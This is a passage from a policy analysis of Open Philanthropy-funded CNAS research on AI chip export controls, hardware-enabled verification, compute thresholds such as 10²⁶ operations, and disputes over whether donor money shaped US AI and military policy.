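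The obvious attack is to extract the secret key, so that a device near the server can respond in place of a chip in China. An owner could also alter the module or exploit a flaw in its software. Aarne, Fist and Withers accept that current commercial protections are not designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. As an intermediate step, they suggest chips that visibly show tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit. They estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Chips with these features would then take several more years to become common, so the system could not have been used to govern the models of 2026.

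Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The CNAS authors had already rejected secret monitoring and back doors, and they wanted independent attackers to test the features before anyone relied on them. These safeguards address spying better than sabotage. An operating licence allows chips to be switched off remotely, so someone who took over the licensing system could disable many at once. A location check poses much less of this risk because it reports where the chip is without shutting it down.

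Checks may also deter buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including possible tracking, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door. The CNAS authors think American firms could gain sales overall, because officials who can verify how a customer uses its chips could replace broad bans with narrower ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use location reports to prove compliance more cheaply. This is plausible for buyers in allied countries, but less so for Chinese ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software based partly on reply times, which suggests that the basic technique is practical.

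The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips within six months. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the government would also study stronger measures, such as anti-tamper features or ways to slow a chip down, and could require them within two years. The bill had not become law after the December 2025 relaxation, and BISI expected the industry to resist it because of its cost and complexity.

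### Scharre's projection and the 10²⁶ threshold

Some laws use compute to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Scharre asked how long a fixed number like this would remain useful. He relied on growth rates measured by the research group Epoch AI:

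| Quantity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | doubles every 10 months |
| Computation per dollar from AI chips | doubles every 2.1 years |
| Compute used in the largest runs | doubles every 7 months |
| Efficiency of language model algorithms | doubles every 8 to 9 months |

Compute grows because developers spend more and each dollar buys more computation. Spending cannot continue to double every 10 months. A training run that cost $50 million in 2022 would cost nearly $40 billion by 2030, around the limit of what Scharre thought private companies could pay. In one projection he therefore lengthened the doubling time for spending by 1.5 months each year, a figure he calls arbitrary. If that slowdown starts in 2022, compute reaches 1,000 times the amount used for GPT-4 after about seven and a half years, around 2030. Better algorithms contribute at least another factor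 of 1,000 over the same period. Scharre therefore projects "effective compute" about one million times that of GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The early part of the projection has held up well. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Doubling that every seven months gives 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which the company xAI released that month, used about the same number. Both models' figures are outside estimates, and a single model is a limited test.

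At the same rates, a fixed threshold would become less useful over time. If GPT-4's final run cost $50 million, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $250 million in 2022. Better chips alone would cut that to about $50 million by 2027, so many more companies could afford a run that large. After five years, better algorithms would also let developers reach the same capability with 100 to 180 times less computation, or under 10²⁴ operations. The threshold would then cover many ordinary models and miss some as capable as those it was written for. Combining both effects, Scharre estimated that the cost of reaching any given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years.

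Scharre still considered compute a promising basis for regulation, since the most capable models would continue to need the most compute. He recommended pairing limits on compute with rules for the models themselves, such as export controls on some trained models, because otherwise a Chinese laboratory could download an open American model. The diffusion framework did restrict model weights, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that it used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify them. The administration later withdrew the framework.

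*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that nearly every major regulation assumes progress comes mainly from larger initial training runs. Developers now also improve models with further training and by letting them reason for longer before answering. This weakens thresholds based on initial training, but it weakens the case for controlling chips much less because, as Egan points out, further training and longer reasoning also use a great deal of compute.

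Lawmakers have continued to use compute thresholds, although President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses their use in the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. California's later law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵, and GovAI expects 103 to 306 models to exceed it by the end of 2028. The European Commission can change the threshold, which would partly address the growing number of models above it if the Commission does so often enough.

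### Does a lead in compute reinforce itself?

Egan expects a country with more compute than its rivals to pull further ahead. Its companies can train the most capable models, run more copies of them and let each copy reason for longer. The developers also use their own models before release to produce training data and run experiments that improve the next generation. Those experiments also need compute, so the advantage compounds.

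Such a loop could stall if followers can easily copy what leaders discover. Egan accepts that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed roughly equally well. Egan thinks this shows that following is easier than leading, but that the country with more compute will still reach each new capability first.

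Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes Chinese advances to better memory management and synthetic data, and describes them as a rational response to the controls. It also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with advanced technology that the controls had failed to prevent. If this is right, the controls could be an example of the "sign uncertainty" that worried Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, because a policy meant to slow China would have helped it become independent.

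Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained its models on H800s that China could import legally until October 2023, and that those chips were only 10% to 30% slower than the ones sold elsewhere. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how tighter controls would work. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". China also wanted self-reliance before the chip controls, and Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. The controls may have made that goal more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers.

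The evidence up to late 2026 does not clearly favor either side. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. Scharre had expected a developer cut off from better hardware to fall two to three years behind, and Egan expected the gap to widen as the controls took hold. But China was never fully cut off, since its companies had the H20 as well as stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. The small gap is evidence against the controls as the United States ran them, but weaker evidence of what strict ones would have done.

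The evidence on chip production supports the controls more strongly. Egan found in July 2025 that China had not shown it could make competitive AI chips at scale, despite a fund of nearly $100 billion. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, though a prototype is far from mass production. The H200 decision has made the effect of the controls harder to judge, because that chip is at least as good for AI as the H100s that smugglers were selling in 2024. Egan and Lennart Heim have argued at CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them, so that it could cut off access later.

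Alongside restrictions, Egan wants the United States to export more compute to partners while keeping the largest training centres at home or with close allies. She warns that broad controls push friendly countries towards other suppliers. A May 2025 agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, more than three times the median estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024. The two governments were still working out the security terms when she wrote.

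## The dispute over influence on US policy

Supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's grants both assume that a think tank can change US policy. They disagree about whether the grants changed what CNAS wrote, whether CNAS then changed policy, and who benefited. Much of the criticism concerns other organisations that Open Philanthropy funds, and readers can easily mistake evidence about them for evidence about CNAS.

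### The case for funding expert advice

Open Philanthropy hopes for something like the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, its model of a study that led to law. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for Ash Carter to brief Senators Nunn and Lugar on the study, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft the bill with their aides. Nunn later said the study had an "astounding effect" and that he and his colleagues built a consensus within three or four weeks. In a footnote to his account for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser also quotes Carter recalling that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The study may therefore have improved and sped up a law that Congress would have passed in some form anyway.

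Muehlhauser makes a much more modest claim about AI. In 2020 he suspected that the governance work he had found helpful had improved the odds of a good outcome, but presumably "by only a very small amount in each case". Even a very small improvement may be worth several million dollars to a funder concerned with transformative AI.

CNAS has rules to address concerns about donors. It accepts money only if it keeps control over content, and it states this condition in a letter for every gift of $250 or more. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, and it takes no money from social-welfare organisations whose main activity is political. It does not lobby, and it takes no institutional positions, so each report gives only its authors' views.

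However, US tax law defines lobbying narrowly. The definition generally excludes testimony that a committee has requested in writing and research that sets out the facts fully and fairly, even if the research ends in a recommendation. CNAS can therefore keep its promise and still try to change the law. It says that leaders of both parties have acted on its work.

### Critics of the donor network

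Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described fellows and researchers who depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Its main subject was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the influence was "all kind of hidden". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that might benefit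 their funder's associates.

Horizon replied that it does not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Both sides thought the network had grown because Congress and the agencies had too few technical experts of their own.

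Politico's article mentions CNAS only briefly. Politico reported that the center had received several grants, that one in 2020 went specifically to Paul Scharre, and that Scharre had since advocated licensing for advanced AI. Scharre was already directing work on unsafe competition in AI in 2017, three years before his first Open Philanthropy grant, and the two 2020 grants totaled about $141,000. Both facts weaken the article's implied connection between the grant and his opinion.

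The Washington Examiner has made a similar argument from the right. Its *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) linked Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The newspaper's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) focused on Ben Buchanan, who moved from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, to the Biden White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the AI company Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that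 big AI companies were using such appointments to shape policy from the inside. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

Neither Examiner article mentions CNAS. The second also concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which makes it hard to show that money changed a grantee's views.

### Critics of CNAS

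Left-wing and anti-interventionist critics worry instead about CNAS's funding from defence companies. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) draws on a study by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks ties between government and business. The study identified 29 defence companies that had funded CNAS. A separate review of 50 major think tanks found that CNAS received more from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019 than any of the others.

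According to the article, CNAS recommended in a report that the military spend tens of billions of dollars on more B-21 bombers, but did not disclose in the report that the bombers' maker, Northrop Grumman, was one of its largest donors. The article also cites a 2015 CNAS report that argued for lifting the ban on exports of American crude oil. CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy made the same case to a Senate committee. CNAS did not disclose either time that four major oil companies supported it. In response, CNAS pointed to its public donor list and its independence policy.

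These critics describe CNAS as an institution that wants to preserve American primacy and finds donors who benefit. If they are right, CNAS would have supported keeping advanced chips from China whether or not Open Philanthropy funded it. Their article appeared 17 months before the first large AI grant, so they could not assess what that money added.

Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) combines the two lines of criticism. It focuses on Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, who also sits on the trust that will choose a majority of Anthropic's board. The article presents his appointment to the trust as a sign that Anthropic, effective altruism and the national security establishment are becoming more closely linked.

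### Did the money change what CNAS wrote?

Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant almost certainly changed how much CNAS wrote about compute. The center's papers on chip smuggling, controls built into chips and the growth of training runs all appeared after July 2022. Such work takes specialists and time, and CNAS would probably have done less of it without the grant.

The evidence that money changed CNAS's conclusions is much weaker. Politico and the Examiner report no case of Open Philanthropy asking CNAS to change them. CNAS's AI programme was warning of a "race to the bottom" in safety before it received any known Open Philanthropy money. Some of the funded work also seems closer to CNAS's views than to Open Philanthropy's. Remler's report on Chinese models recommends no talks with Beijing, and the current project aims to preserve an American advantage in computing.

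A donor can influence research even when the think tank keeps editorial control, because the donor decides which projects to pay for. Researchers who hope for renewed funding may also avoid conclusions that would annoy the donor, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. Flournoy conceded the general problem in 2014, saying that "every funder has intent" and that a think tank must keep that bias out of its analysis. Disclosure at least lets readers judge for themselves. Four of the compute reports credit Open Philanthropy, which is better disclosure than Responsible Statecraft found in the bomber report.

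### Chip controls and location checks

The Nunn-Lugar law offers a standard for judging whether a report changed policy. Carter directly shaped that law by helping to write it. A citation, a briefing that officials acted on, or an author who took the report's ideas into government would show that a report contributed to a policy. If officials only adopted a position that the report also took, the evidence shows only that they agreed with it.

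The available evidence does not connect the October 2022 chip controls to the CNAS grants. The administration issued the rules three months after the first large grant, and the earlier, smaller awards had gone mainly to Danzig's outreach and to military AI. The chip-smuggling papers that Open Philanthropy funded came out from 2023 onwards and dealt with rules that already existed.

The evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced policy is stronger for CSET than for CNAS. According to the Examiner, Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. CNAS also had access to the Biden administration, which at least 16 of its former affiliates had joined by early 2021. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded CNAS, was coordinating Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. But Campbell had left CNAS in 2009, long before the grants, and officials' past ties to CNAS do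 not show that any of them used its papers.

The timing is more consistent with CNAS influence in the case of location checks. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* in 2024, and members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The report proposed a broader system than the bill did. Other groups have also wanted location checks, including the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. CNAS could have contributed to the bill, but this evidence shows only that the report and the bill both called for location checks.

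Egan and Heim advised renting chips to China rather than selling them, but the government has done the reverse. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department restricted access to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers had been renting computing power.

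### The compute threshold in the 2023 order

Scharre's main paper on compute thresholds came out in 2024 and started from President Biden's October 2023 order, so it cannot have been the source of the order's 10²⁶ figure. He had earlier supported licences for advanced AI, but the order required reporting, not licensing. The evidence therefore shows at most that Scharre agreed with the threshold, not that he influenced it.

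The RAND Corporation, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, has a stronger claim than CNAS to have influenced US policy. That October, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected the following week. The description and date fit the executive order on AI. Matheny had an interest in RAND looking influential, but his remark is more direct evidence than the dates that connect CNAS to the policy.

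Scharre's 2024 paper may have had more influence later, since the short-lived diffusion framework of January 2025 included the kind of export controls on trained models that he had recommended. Again, the order of events is consistent with the paper having contributed but doesn't show that it did.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

CNAS's clearest links to policy are through people. As a Pentagon official, Scharre led the group that drafted the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. That was before he joined CNAS and five years before its first Open Philanthropy grant. Michael Horowitz, who wrote CNAS's 2021 report on confidence-building measures with Scharre, joined the Pentagon in 2022. His office led the revision of the directive, and the department issued the revised version in January 2023.

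Horowitz's move is reasonable evidence that CNAS contributed to US policy, since he had worked out his views partly there before helping to write the rules. But Open Philanthropy does not get the credit, because Carnegie Corporation paid for the 2021 report and Horowitz was also a professor at the University of Pennsylvania with a long record on the subject.

In October 2022, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two years later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over such decisions, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement. CNAS had pursued the same aim in unofficial talks that Carnegie began funding in September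 2021 and that Open Philanthropy's working-group grant probably also supported. Such talks are private, so their influence on US policy can't be ruled out, but the public evidence shows only that CNAS and the administration agreed.

Many other experts wanted the same thing, so it is harder to trace the idea to anyone. Before the US-China summit of May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two presidents reaffirm the nuclear commitment and discuss how to handle AI errors. At the summit, the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful AI models. Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting those models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

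In September the governments went further, agreeing to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The incident channel resembles what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed for autonomous vehicles and what CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* recommended in 2025. Xinhua's summary doesn't define an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a collision between two drones.

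After Xi and Donald Trump met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement relies on human involvement, a safeguard that Danzig considered weak. If his work had shaped it, it would probably also have covered testing, accidents or shared controls.

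### Whose interests did the work serve?

The charge of self-interest rests on Open Philanthropy's close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. In 2023 Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Critics such as Raji argue that licensing would favour the few companies that could afford it, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

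Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. That is plausible for a reporting rule with a high threshold, but a licence could still protect established companies from newcomers at the frontier. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in 2023 that licensing looked "like picking winners". Moskovitz promised to give away any return on his investment in Anthropic, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This removes most of his personal financial motive, though his charity would still have more to give if Anthropic did well.

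American AI developers gain if chip controls leave Chinese rivals with less compute, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, while chipmakers and makers of chipmaking equipment lose sales. CNAS's donors in fiscal year 2020 included Qualcomm, Applied Materials and the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to InfluenceWatch, so its researchers' support for the controls went against the commercial interests of some of its donors. Defence contractors have no obvious stake in the details of chip licensing. CNAS's long-standing concern with American power explains the position better than any donor's influence does, and suggests that CNAS would have backed some controls without Open Philanthropy.

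The concern about Fontaine's position is harder to dismiss. Anthropic announced his appointment to its trust in June 2025, the month of the second large grant to CNAS. No public evidence links the two events, and trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Fontaine now helps oversee an AI developer while running CNAS, which publishes on rules for AI developers and their Chinese competitors. Even if he never interferes with a report, readers have reason to want that relationship disclosed in it.

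### Politics since 2025

The Trump administration has become openly hostile to effective altruism. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) interpret the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reports the accusation that people tied to Moskovitz were fuelling a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism".

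The administration had also fought Anthropic directly by labelling it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic, PBS News reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

CNAS has lost some official favour, though apparently for other reasons. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth signed a Defense Department memorandum, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026). It cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, including two at CNAS, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* (2026) confirmed the policy. The memorandum allows officers already enrolled to finish. It covers only the fellowships, though some summaries describe a broader limit on ties with think tanks.

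Nothing in it concerns AI or Open Philanthropy. Brookings, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Atlantic Council lost two fellowships each, and Harvard lost 21. The department wanted new partners with "minimal public expressions in opposition" to it, which may be hard for any think tank that gives independent advice on defence.

These conflicts probably make Coefficient Giving's name on a report a disadvantage with some officials, although the same officials have taken up many of the subjects it funds. In October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous", in charge of setting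 up incident reporting.
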